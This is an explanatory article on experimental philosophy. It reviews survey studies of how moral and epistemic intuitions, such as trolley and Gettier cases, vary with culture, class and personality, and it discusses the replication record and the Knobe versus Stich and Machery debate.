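# Cultural and demographic variation in moral and philosophical intuitions, and how well the findings replicate

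## Judgements about cases and how they are surveyed

Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods, most often questionnaires, to study philosophical questions. One of its best-known lines of research, which began in 2001, concerns whether people's judgements about imagined situations differ with their culture, gender, social class or personality. This matters because philosophers have long used such judgements as evidence for or against theories of knowledge, free will and right action. If the judgements depend on who makes them, it becomes unclear whose should count as evidence.

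### The method of cases

A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon could save all five by killing him and transplanting his organs. She asks him, and he declines. May she operate anyway? In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) reports that everyone she put the case to said no.

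Utilitarians hold, roughly, that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome for everyone's well-being. In this case, utilitarianism seems to imply that the surgeon should operate, since five people would live and one would die. This contradicts the verdict that she may not, so either the theory or the verdict must be wrong. Critics of utilitarianism conclude that the theory is wrong. Kamm (2024) notes that philosophers who deny that it is always right to bring about the greater good have cited this case in their support.

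A utilitarian can reply in two ways. One is to deny that the theory endorses the killing, because news of it would frighten people away from hospitals and more of them would die. The critic then amends the story so that nobody ever finds out, and the argument starts again. The other is to keep the theory and give up the judgement that the killing is wrong, on the ground that our horror at it comes from a rule that serves us well nearly everywhere but gives the wrong answer here.

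Philosophers often work with pairs of cases. In a story that Thomson takes from Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. Everybody Thomson asked said that he may. The surgeon's choice is also between one death and five, but the verdict there is the opposite, so something other than the number of deaths must explain the difference. Foot's explanation was that killing one person is worse than letting five die, but the driver who does nothing kills five, whereas the surgeon who does nothing only lets five die. Thomson tests this with a third story, in which a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley. If he does nothing he lets the five die, and if he throws the switch he kills one, so on Foot's principle he may not throw it. Thomson thinks he may, and rejects the principle. She reports what everybody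 said about the surgeon and the driver, but for the bystander she reports her own feeling and allows that some people may be less comfortable with it.

This procedure is called the method of cases. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Edouard Machery reserves the name for using cases to test a philosophical claim, rather than to illustrate one or start a discussion. These claims are usually about what must be true in every possible situation, so an invented story can refute one by describing a single possible exception.

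John Rawls described a broader procedure, reflective equilibrium, that starts from verdicts of this kind. A person begins with considered judgements, meaning ones made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They look for principles that would account for these judgements, then adjust the judgements and principles until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a principle influences this process only through the judgements of the person deliberating, so people who start with different judgements may reach different conclusions, though enough revision could also bring them together.

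### What an intuition is, and what a survey records

Philosophers often call these verdicts intuitions, but they disagree about what an intuition is. Some hold that it is a special state of mind, quite unlike an everyday opinion. Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, uses a distinction from psychology, on which we are aware of the answer in an intuitive judgement but not of the process that produced it, much as we see fear in a face without attending to the position of the eyebrows. Machery rejects the notion of intuition and thinks a reader of a philosophical case makes the same sort of judgement as a reader of a newspaper story.

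The survey research can proceed without settling this. It treats an intuition as a person's unargued judgement about a described case or a principle, and researchers usually infer that judgement from an answer on a form. The inference can be wrong. Someone with no view may tick a box at random. Someone else may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask, because "know" in ordinary English can mean no more than "feel sure", as when a gambler says he just knew that his horse would win.

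Frank Jackson, a prominent defender of the method of cases, agreed in 1998 that what intuitions people have is an empirical question, but thought it was usually enough to consult one's own or try a case on one's students. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, warn that a classroom poll can mislead because students who raise their hands can see how their neighbours vote, the teacher has authority over them, and a teacher who expects a certain result may think he sees it.

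They also give an example in which informal questioning and a survey gave different results. Many philosophers hold that unfelt pain is impossible. Christopher Hill asked some informants about a badly injured soldier who says he is in no pain. He reported in 2009 that they were all inclined to dismiss as absurd the idea that the soldier still had a severe pain. Reuter and Sytsma later gave 57 people a short description of soldiers who neither show nor report any pain until the battle is over. Seventy per cent chose the description in which the soldier has a pain during the battle but does not feel it. Other researchers have criticised the pain studies, and the two stories are not identical, but Hill's informants were a poor guide to what a larger group would say.

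### Why researchers looked for differences between groups

Reuter and Sytsma compared one group's judgements with what philosophers expected. Interest in comparing different groups came from a thought experiment in Stephen Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Stich imagined people who reason very differently from us and whose intuitions about good reasoning fit the way they reason. If we may use our intuitions to show that our ways of forming beliefs are the rational ones, they may use theirs to show the same about their own. Critics replied that Stich had invented these people and that nobody had shown such a group to be psychologically possible.

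Research in psychology made that reply harder to defend. Richard Nisbett and his collaborators compared East Asians with Americans of European ancestry and reported large differences in attention, memory, categorisation and explanation. They described East Asian thought as more holistic, meaning focused on context and relationships, and Western thought as more analytic, meaning focused on an object and the rules that apply to its category. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, working in Brazil and the United States, had found that moral judgements about disgusting but harmless acts differed sharply between social classes.

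Neither group of psychologists had studied intuitions about knowledge. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich set out to do so in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They worried that philosophers may agree about a case because they share a culture, class and training, and that their agreement may therefore tell us little about knowledge itself. If normal, flourishing people elsewhere judge the same case differently, philosophers need a reason to prefer their own group's judgement, and it is hard to see what that reason would be (the full argument from variation has several more steps).

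### One study from start to finish

Most of this research uses vignettes, short stories that a participant reads before answering a question. The best-known vignette in the 2001 paper concerns Bob and his friend Jill. Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He is unaware that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but his reason has nothing to do with the car Jill now drives. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such stories in a 1963 paper to argue against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The standard verdict is that Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car.

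Weinberg and colleagues had reason to expect a cultural difference. Work by Ara Norenzayan and Nisbett suggested that East Asians are more inclined than Westerners to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners are more inclined to focus on causes. A Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge and differs mainly in how the belief is connected to the fact, so East Asian participants should be more likely to say that Bob knows.

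After reading the story, participants chose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. In other studies, participants rate their agreement on a numbered scale, often from 1 to 7, which can capture degrees of confidence. A forced choice is easier to interpret but doesn't distinguish people who are unsure from those who are certain.

The participants were undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey, most of them in introductory classes and large lectures. The researchers sorted them into groups with an ethnic identification questionnaire that Nisbett had used and passed on. The Buick story had 66 Western and 23 East Asian participants. All of them were studying in the United States, which limits what the comparison can show about people in Asia. This concern has become more pressing since 2010, when Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Norenzayan argued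 in *The Weirdest People in the World?* that behavioural scientists habitually generalise about all humans from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are unusual on many measures. A WEIRD sample may be fine for finding out what WEIRD people think, but it becomes a problem when a researcher treats it as a sample of everybody.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to cultures, so a study that compares cultures has to use groups that already exist. Sytsma and colleagues call this a quasi-experiment. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as wealth or fluency in English, and any of these differences could produce a gap in the answers.

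In the Buick study, 17 of the 66 Western students (26 per cent) said that Bob really knows, compared with 13 of the 23 East Asian students (57 per cent). The effect size, or how large the difference is, is therefore 31 percentage points. (With a numbered scale, researchers usually divide the difference between the two averages by the spread of the answers.) This estimate is very uncertain because the groups are small. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 54 points, so the data are compatible with either a modest difference or a very large one.

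Statistical significance is separate from the size of a gap. The p-value is the probability that samples like these would show a gap at least this large if the two populations did not differ at all, and by convention researchers count a result as significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Weinberg and colleagues give 0.0064 for the Buick story, using Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts. However, 0.0064 is the probability of getting exactly these counts. The usual two-sided test also adds in the other outcomes that are no more probable, which brings the p-value to about 0.010. The Buick result is significant either way, but some other results in the paper are not. For a story about a zebra in a zoo, the published figure for Western students against students of South Asian descent is 0.0499, and the usual calculation gives about 0.13.

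Statistical significance can mislead when samples are very large or small. With thousands of participants, a gap of two or three points can be significant even when nearly everyone agrees. Knobe makes a similar point against Machery and Stich, arguing that the studies they cite for significant differences between groups also show a surprising amount of agreement. With few participants, a study has low statistical power, meaning it can easily miss a real difference. In another of the 2001 comparisons, 2 of 10 Western students and 10 of 31 East Asian students attributed knowledge. Weinberg and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but with only ten Western students, the comparison could hardly have detected one unless it was huge.

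Weinberg and colleagues did try to catch misreadings, using a further story about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, is right about half the time, and is right on this occasion. Anyone who takes "really knows" to mean "feels sure" ought to say that Dave knows. Only 2 of 61 Western students and none of the eight East Asian students said so. This is reassuring about the Western group, but with only eight answers the check is weak for the East Asian group. On the concern that students were guessing, Weinberg and colleagues point out that many wrote short explanations beside their answers. That suggests at least a little thought, though it hardly meets the conditions that Rawls set for a considered judgement.

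Other researchers usually carry out the last step, replication. In a direct replication, they put the same story and the same question to new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials, such as another Gettier case. If a direct replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or the new participants may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. A conceptual replication may fail because of the new story. Even a successful direct replication carries over any flaw in the original wording.

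A study of names shows how much wording can matter. Machery and colleagues asked students at Rutgers and in Hong Kong whom a speaker is talking about when he uses a man's name without knowing that the man stole the credit for a famous theorem. The two groups tended to answer differently. Direct replications have given mixed results, according to Sytsma and colleagues, but the difference appeared again when researchers asked the question more clearly. The Buick result has held up less well. By 2011 Nagel was already presenting evidence that ethnicity has no significant effect on judgements about who knows what, including in the kinds of case that interest philosophers.

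## What counts as a difference between groups

In the Buick study, most of the East Asian students said that Bob really knows, and most of the Western students said that he only believes. People tend to imagine this kind of result, a majority reversal, when they hear that intuitions vary with culture. Groups' answers can also differ in other ways, and these differences do not all raise the same problem.

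### Four kinds of disagreement

Two groups can differ even when their majorities agree. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another think that an act is wrong, the groups differ by 30 percentage points. That is a much larger difference than a reversal in which 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of the other think the act is wrong.

People can also disagree within groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalysed a large international survey by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and said whether a person there could have free will. 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. If the question has one right answer, about half of the participants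 got it wrong, and cultural differences explain little or none of that error.

Finally, one person can hold contradictory views. In an experiment Shaun Nichols and Knobe published in 2007, participants read about a deterministic "Universe A". Some were asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and most said no. Others were asked about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and children, and most said he is fully morally responsible. These answers cannot both be true. Each participant saw only one of the questions, but random assignment should make the two groups alike. If most people would give the first answer and most would give the second, some would give both. With majorities of 80 and 70 per cent, for example, at least half would.

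Knobe uses three terms for these tensions. Intuitions are unstable if answers to the same question "vary dramatically" with a person's group or situation. They are inconsistent if a person's answers to different questions cannot all be true. They conflict if one psychological process draws people towards one answer and another draws them towards the opposite. Conflict is one possible explanation of a split like the one over free will. A conflict can be stable if the same two processes operate in people everywhere.

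All three imply that some intuitions are wrong, but they suggest different responses. If cultures gave opposite answers about free will, that would favour neither answer, though it might make a philosopher suspicious of relying on her own reaction. A conflict, by contrast, might help to settle the question. If psychologists showed that the pull towards compatibilism (the view that we can have free will even if earlier events determine everything we do) comes from a confusion, that would be a reason to discount it and lean towards incompatibilism. Researchers disagree about which of the two pulls comes from a confusion, and Knobe takes no position on whether such arguments work. Inconsistency is the most familiar of the three problems, and reflective equilibrium is one long-established way of dealing with it.

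### How much a gap tells us

When Knobe pools studies of what a name refers to, 56 per cent of Western participants and 45 per cent of Asian participants give a particular answer. Technically this is a majority reversal, since 55 per cent of the Asian participants reject that answer.

Two people picked at random from the first group disagree if exactly one of them gives answer A. If *p* is the share of the group that gives answer A, this can happen in two ways, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 49 per cent. It is also about 49 per cent in the second group. If we pick one person from each group, and *q* is the second group's share, the chance is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), or about 51 per cent. So two people from different groups are only slightly more likely to disagree than two people from the same group.

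If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another answer yes to a question, two members of the same group disagree 32 per cent of the time and two people from different groups disagree 68 per cent of the time.

| Share giving answer A in each group | Chance of disagreement within the first group | Within the second group | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% and 45% (what a name refers to) | 49.3% | 49.5% | 50.6% |
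| 57% and 26% (East Asian and Western students, Buick story) | 49.1% | 38.2% | 53.2% |
| 90% and 60% (invented) | 18% | 48% | 42% |
| 80% and 20% (invented) | 32% | 32% | 68% |

The chance that two people from different groups disagree exceeds the average chance for two people from the same group by (*p* − *q*)², the square of the gap. A gap of 11 points adds only about 1 point of disagreement, while a gap of 60 points adds 36. The original Buick result, taken at face value, adds about 9 points. In the 90 and 60 per cent example, members of the second group disagree with each other more often than with members of the first, because the first group is nearly unanimous.

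This calculation measures how well group membership predicts disagreement, but not whether a gap matters. Even a small gap can matter a lot when a decision depends on it. Pooled percentages can also hide differences. The studies behind the 56 and 45 per cent figures used several stories, and Knobe reports that some of them produced gaps in opposite directions, which partly cancel out in the total.

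### The same answer or the same pattern

Many findings in this field are about how people's answers change when a researcher changes the story. Suppose 90 per cent of one group say that a man acted intentionally when his action has a harmful side effect, and 60 per cent say so when the side effect is helpful. In another group, the figures are 40 and 10 per cent. Both groups show a 30-point effect in the same direction, so a researcher could truthfully report that the effect is robust across groups. But in both stories, most of the first group say the man acted intentionally and most of the second group do not.

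*Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* (Knobe, 2023) describes a real example of a shared pattern, from a study of law. Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed people in seven countries, including Brazil, Lithuania and the United States. Some participants judged whether there are laws with certain defects, such as being secret from the people who must obey them, and others judged whether there could be such laws. In every country, people agreed more that such laws exist than that they are possible. Since anything that exists must be possible, people in all seven countries seem to share an inconsistency.

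Whether the survey about free will found a cultural difference depends on which comparison we make. Participants in different regions gave similar answers about the deterministic universe. But the survey also included a second story, in which a person acts on his own although he could not have done otherwise. The difference between the answers to the two stories was smaller in Asia than elsewhere.

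### Thirty studies against a hundred

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that the literature as a whole points towards agreement between groups. He counted 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants, and called the combined results "downright shocking". Some studies had tested people in several cultures, some had found that young children show the same odd patterns as adults, and others had failed to replicate earlier findings of difference. Knobe acknowledged exceptions, including judgements about moral responsibility and about what names refer to. He suggested that intuitions might be so similar because the capacities behind them are innate.

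In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) replied that Knobe had cherry-picked his evidence. Their table lists 100 studies by 205 researchers, and every study reported a difference. Knobe cited only four of the papers on their list. They also accused him of quoting selectively from the papers he did use. He had cited a study by James Beebe and colleagues as evidence that cultures agree about whether moral claims are objectively true, without mentioning that it also found differences between age groups.

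Neither list is a systematic review, in which researchers set rules for searching and inclusion beforehand, collect every study that meets them and record null results along with positive ones. Knobe gave no table showing which 30 studies he counted. One study he cites, on whether people are more reluctant to say that someone knows something when more is at stake, had 3,530 participants, which would be more than a quarter of his total if he counted it. Stich and Machery say they spent "a couple of afternoons" starting their list, took many entries from a chapter of Machery's book, asked colleagues for more and stopped at 100. Because they listed only studies that found differences, we cannot use their table to estimate what proportion of all studies find differences.

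Stich and Machery put their total at over 40 million participants, but nearly all of these come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. Their table lists 39,610,000 subjects for it, which appears to be a count of decisions rather than people. *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, an earlier exchange between the two sides on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, gave a count of 90 studies and more than 75,000 participants. Stich and Machery themselves call the 40 million total "rather misleading" and say that over 93,000 participants remain without the three largest studies. The remaining rows of the table do add up to about that number, but two papers by Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz are each listed with 7,263 people, which suggests that the table counts one sample twice.

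The table also uses a broad notion of a demographic group. Only 46 of the 100 rows mention culture, and 12 of those concern what names refer to. About a third of the rows concern only training in philosophy or individual traits such as personality, thinking style and working memory. Stich and Machery include such traits because a philosopher's intuitions would be just as open to doubt if they depended on her personality as on her culture. This is reasonable for judging whether we can trust intuitions, but less helpful for judging whether people in different cultures agree, which was mostly Knobe's concern. He replied that he had never denied the effects of personality, though he accepted that differences between philosophers and everyone else count as demographic differences too.

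Two of the papers in the table have titles that report similarity between groups. One, by Konika Banerjee and colleagues, says that moral judgements are robust across gender, education, politics and religion. The other, by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, reports no cross-cultural difference in the Buick case, and Knobe had cited it as evidence for robustness. These entries need not be mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues had 8,778 participants, enough to detect a very small gap, and the table refers readers to a footnote in Kim and Yuan's paper. But they show that a paper can contain evidence of both difference and similarity, so counting papers cannot settle the dispute.

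Knobe makes this argument at length in his 2023 reply. He says that many of the studies in the table found the same pattern in every group, and that the groups differed only in degree. His best example is a survey by Florian Cova and colleagues of more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. Participants imagined disagreeing with someone about whether a thing was beautiful, and then chose whether only one of them was correct, both were, or neither was. The proportions varied between regions, but in every region the least popular answer was that only one person was correct. This study would belong in both a count of significant differences and a count of shared patterns.

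However, Knobe discusses only three topics in detail, which is too few to show how often the pattern holds across 100 studies. One of the three does not fit the description. Erin Robbins and colleagues found that people in some societies showed the reverse of the American pattern when they judged whether a leader had intentionally caused a side effect. Knobe attributes this to deference to high chiefs rather than to a different idea of acting intentionally. A further experiment supports his explanation, since the answers changed when the researchers replaced the chief with a commoner. Still, a philosopher who used the original story as evidence would get opposite verdicts in different places.

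Researchers have no agreed standard for how large a difference has to be before it counts. A reader of Daily Nous asked whether 53 and 57 per cent are really different answers, and proposed that researchers agree on a standard. Knobe replied that the two sides disagree about what the effect sizes mean, not about how large they are. According to him, everyone accepts that ordinary people in different cultures differ little about beauty or about the effect of high stakes, and that philosophers differ from them a lot. That may be true of those examples, but the lack of a standard is a problem elsewhere. Knobe defines instability as dramatic variation and stability as surprising similarity but gives no figure for either, so a gap of 15 or 20 points could count as one or the other depending on what the reader expected.

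An overall count also combines topics that may differ in how much they vary across cultures. Knobe suggests that culture may have more influence on moral and religious judgements, because parents talk to their children about right and wrong and about God, but hardly ever about puzzles in the theory of knowledge. About half of the studies in Stich and Machery's table concern moral judgements. If Knobe is right, a table with a different mix of topics would show a different amount of variation, even if every study in it were sound.

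### Which studies other researchers repeat

The longest part of Knobe's 2019 survey concerns replications, including five papers that report failures to replicate earlier findings of difference. Stich and Machery point out that all of those earlier findings came from two papers, one by Weinberg and colleagues in 2001 and the other on gender by Wesley Buckwalter and Stich. Both openly challenged the use of intuitions as evidence and were meant to provoke, so other researchers wanted to check them. Stich, who co-wrote both, and Machery accept that the failures are real and important, and they left every study that had failed to replicate out of their table. But two such unusual papers are a poor guide to how well other findings of difference would replicate.

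Findings of agreement had attracted less scrutiny. Stich and Machery say that, as far as they know, nobody had published an attempt to replicate any of the cross-cultural or developmental studies that Knobe cited. This seems too strong. One of those studies found that four-year-olds, like adults, are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful, and Knobe lists three later papers that he says replicated and extended it. Another found that people in four cultures tend to deny knowledge in Gettier cases, and he cites a larger follow-up. Stich and Machery co-wrote that follow-up with others, and they include it in their own table because it reported differences by personality, age and reflectiveness. They may have meant only direct replications, but by 2021 some findings of agreement had at least faced further tests.

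Many of the findings in their table may need retesting too. Nineteen of the 100 studies had fewer than 100 participants. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if the gap in its sample happens to be large, so a list of significant results from small studies tends to exaggerate the true gaps. Small samples can also make a replication misleading. When a team led by Cova failed to repeat a finding that linked people's attitudes to love with their judgements about names, Machery and two colleagues concluded that the team had tested too few people to detect the effect.

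## Judgements about knowledge across cultures and social classes

Gettier cases like the Buick story are meant to show that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. Philosophers had accepted this so quickly that the 2001 report of a cultural reversal came as a shock. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan counted 404 citations of the report by May 2014. Much of the debate assumed the reversal was real and focused on how to interpret it. Ernest Sosa, for instance, suggested that students from different backgrounds had filled in the story's details differently, and so weren't disagreeing about the same case.

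### The other results from 2001

Weinberg and colleagues also gave the Buick story to 23 Rutgers students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent. They set these students' answers aside at first because they had no reason to expect a difference. Fourteen of the 23 (61 per cent) said that Bob really knows, an even higher proportion than among the East Asian students.

Another set of stories, based on the philosopher Keith Lehrer's Truetemp example, concerns people who are reliable without realising it. In one, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature. Unaware of this change, he comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Externalists about knowledge think that the reliability of a belief's source can matter even if the believer is unaware of it, while internalists think that only what the believer can find by introspection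 matters.

Weinberg and colleagues expected East Asian students to be more concerned with the community and less willing to credit a lone individual with a strange new ability. They therefore wrote two further versions, one in which the elders of John's community send scientists to rewire his brain and another in which a meteor changes the brains of everyone on an island. As they predicted, the difference between the groups was significant only in the Charles version.

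The remaining stories involve deceptions that could have happened but didn't. In one, Jim has read evidence that nicotine alone doesn't cause cancer, and the tobacco companies could have invented that evidence. In the zebra stories, a father at the zoo correctly identifies a zebra, but he could not have told it apart from a mule cleverly painted to look like one.

To compare social classes, the researchers approached adults near shops in downtown New Brunswick, New Jersey, and offered them McDonald's gift certificates. They classed people who had never attended college as low in socioeconomic status and everyone else as high.

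The p-values in this table are two-sided ones, recalculated from the published counts.

| Story | "Really knows", first group | "Really knows", second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick | Western: 17 of 66 (26%) | East Asian: 13 of 23 (57%) | 0.010 |
| Buick | Western: 17 of 66 (26%) | South Asian: 14 of 23 (61%) | 0.004 |
| Charles and the rock | Western: 61 of 189 (32%) | East Asian: 3 of 25 (12%) | 0.038 |
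| John and the elders | Western: 77 of 217 (35%) | East Asian: 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.46 |
| The island | Western: 2 of 10 (20%) | East Asian: 10 of 31 (32%) | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | Western: 7 of 66 (11%) | South Asian: 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.042 |
| Zebra | Western: 19 of 62 (31%) | South Asian: 12 of 24 (50%) | 0.13 |
| Nicotine | No college: 12 of 24 (50%) | Some college: 6 of 35 (17%) | 0.010 |
| Zebra | No college: 8 of 24 (33%) | Some college: 4 of 34 (12%) | 0.057 |

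Weinberg and colleagues reported seven of these nine differences as significant. Five are significant on the usual calculation, and neither zebra result is among them. The Buick story is the only one in which the majorities of the two groups gave opposite answers. In the Charles story, large majorities of both groups said that he only believes, rather than knows.

The evidence that East Asian students care more about the community is weaker than it looks. The gap between the groups shrank from 20 points in the Charles story to 10 points in the story about the elders, but with only 25 East Asian students in one group and 20 in the other, chance could easily produce a change of that size. The gap was statistically significant in only one of the stories, but that does not show that the two gaps differ.

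The class differences are large, particularly for the nicotine story, but Weinberg and colleagues had no theory to explain them. They suggested that people with less education may have lower minimum standards for knowledge, or that people with more education may give more weight to mere possibilities. Years of education are a rough measure of class. People who never went to college may also differ from others in age, or in how used they are to answering odd hypothetical questions.

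### Repeating the Buick study

Nagel was already arguing in 2011 that ethnicity makes no significant difference to judgements about knowledge. She expected agreement because she thought that we judge what people know with the same mental capacity we use to work out what they believe and want, and that this capacity is universal. Stich (2011) replied in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?* that no single understanding of this capacity makes both claims true. He also complained that Nagel had cited experimental results without publishing the details needed to assess them.

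*Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs* (Nagel, San Juan and Mar, 2013) tentatively reported no difference between ethnic groups in an experiment at a Canadian university, but the groups were small. Kim and Yuan count 21 East Asian participants, and a later paper by Machery and others gives 24. The Buick story was also the seventeenth that each participant read, and they could answer yes, no or unclear. Anyone who said yes then had to choose whether the character knows or only feels as if she knows. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that this biased the results, because the follow-up could change a yes to a no but not the reverse.

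Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the 2001 study with four sets of data, two collected online and two in person, mostly in Britain. He found no significant differences between ethnic groups or social classes. Only one of his data sets used exactly the original story and method, according to Kim and Yuan, and it included 42 East Asian participants. In another, he replaced the American cars with a Toyota and a Honda.

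Kim and Yuan tried to stay closer to the original. They gave the Buick story, word for word and on its own, to students at Yale, another university in the north-eastern United States. Their sample included 82 East Asian and 58 white students. In the East Asian group, 85.4 per cent answered that Bob only believes, compared with 86.2 per cent of the white group. The two groups were also about equally confident.

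A study of this size would almost certainly have detected a true gap of 31 points, as in the original sample, but could easily have missed a small one. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a gap of 10 points is compatible with both the original result and the replication. Given these percentages, though, most people in both groups would still deny that Bob knows even if the gap were 10 points.

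Kim and Yuan give two reasons to doubt that Americanisation explains why their East Asian students showed no cultural difference. The East Asian students at Rutgers would have been Americanised too, and answers at Yale varied little by first language: 87 per cent of the 45 East Asian students who grew up speaking English said that Bob only believes, as did 84 per cent of the 37 who did not. Yale is also much more selective than Rutgers, which might explain the different results, but most of Seyedsayamdost's East Asian participants, who were not from Yale, also denied knowledge.

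There is less evidence against the South Asian result. John Turri presented a Gettier story from the 2001 paper in stages to 27 people in India, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Eighty-five per cent denied knowledge, far more than the 39 per cent of South Asian students who did so at Rutgers. But presenting the story in stages may have helped people follow it, so this is not a direct replication, and nobody knows how well the site's users represent India.

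### Gettier cases in other languages

None of these studies tested whether people judge Gettier cases the same way in other languages. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. This was partly a test of Stich's own earlier claim.

In one of their stories, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home from work. He rings a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul believes, with good reason, that his wife is in hospital, and he is right by luck.

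The researchers asked participants about Paul's knowledge in two ways. The plain question was whether he knew. The contrast question was whether he knew, or felt as if he knew but did not actually know. It was meant to catch people who use "know" loosely to mean "feel sure". Unlike Nagel and colleagues, the researchers put the contrast question to all participants, regardless of their earlier answers.

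On the contrast question, answers did not differ significantly between the four countries, and 65 to 95 per cent of participants denied that the character knew, depending on the country and the story. On the plain question, most American, Brazilian and Japanese participants denied knowledge, but nearly two thirds of the Bengali speakers said the character knew. Machery and colleagues suggest that this is because the usual Bengali word for knowing, *jáná*, does not always distinguish knowledge from belief.

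The researchers analysed answers from only 245 of the 521 people they surveyed. They excluded some for failing comprehension checks, and many others for judging that a character's belief was unjustified in at least one of the stories. Excluding this second group is reasonable, because someone who thinks a belief is unjustified can deny that it is knowledge without rejecting the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. But it cut the number of Indian participants from 78 to 40. The researchers also ran the analysis on all 409 people who had understood the stories, and the overall pattern was similar.

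Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) ran the largest study of this kind, reported in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. They gave the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analysed the answers of 2,230. Participants included Nasa people from Colombia, who do not live in an industrial society. On the contrast question, 70 to 90 per cent of people at 23 of the 24 sites denied that Paul knew. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too few to support a firm conclusion.

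The answers to the plain question were much less uniform. At 13 of the sites, neither answer had a clear majority. In Portugal, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, significant majorities said that Paul did not know. In France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon, and among the Bedouins, significant majorities said that he did. The study that did most to establish agreement about Gettier cases also found opposite majorities in some places, including the United Kingdom and France. These differences don't follow an East-West divide or any other obvious geographical pattern.

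Machery and colleagues think that the plain question picks up loose uses of "know" and its translations, while the contrast question measures what people really think about knowledge. The four-country study gives this view some support. People chose "felt as if he knew" far less often for an ordinary case of knowledge than for a Gettier case, so the wording alone doesn't lead people to deny knowledge.

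Another worry is that Paul was wrong about which hospital his wife was in and why she was there, and the option saying that he only thought he knew is a natural way to record those mistakes. The Japanese participants in the four-country study answered the contrast question about Gettier cases much as they answered it about a character whose belief was false. They may have thought that neither character had knowledge, or some of them may have focused on what the character in the Gettier case got wrong and overlooked that the belief in question was true.

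Agreement about the hospital story also doesn't show that people everywhere have the same concept of knowledge. Machery and colleagues point out that different cultures could all require something more than justified true belief but differ on what that is, and would then disagree about other Gettier stories. Even among English speakers, judgements depend heavily on the story. Starmans and Friedman found that most people without philosophical training attribute knowledge in many Gettier cases, though not all.

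Turri and colleagues reported in 2015 that people attributed knowledge about as often in a Gettier story involving a counterfeit object as in a matched story without the element of luck. A large group of psychologists tested this again in a 2024 Registered Replication Report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects the data. They gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions, and in the combined sample people were less willing to attribute knowledge when a belief was true by luck. Because each participant judged both kinds of case, this result doesn't depend on whether most people attributed knowledge or on how loosely a language uses its word for "know".

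### Reflectiveness, personality and age

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, as well as national or linguistic group, predicted answers in the 24-site study. The test has three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and people who solved more of them were more likely to deny that Paul knew. After allowing for country, age, gender and personality, people who solved all three had about twice the odds of denying knowledge on the plain question as people who solved none, and 2.7 times the odds on the contrast question. On the contrast question, for example, if 75 per cent of those who solved none denied knowledge, about 89 per cent of those who solved all three would.

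Machery and colleagues take this to suggest that people who attribute knowledge to Paul are making a slip, rather than using a different concept. That is possible, but a correlation with puzzle scores doesn't show that thinking harder changes anyone's answer. People who do well on the test may also be better educated or more used to looking for a trick. Earlier studies found no effect of reflection on judgements about philosophical cases, and Machery and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain the discrepancy.

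Answers also varied with personality. Conscientious people were less likely to deny knowledge, and people open to new experiences were more likely to deny it on the contrast question. To illustrate the effect of conscientiousness, the researchers say that if 80 per cent of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The questionnaire measured personality crudely, with only ten items, two for each trait.

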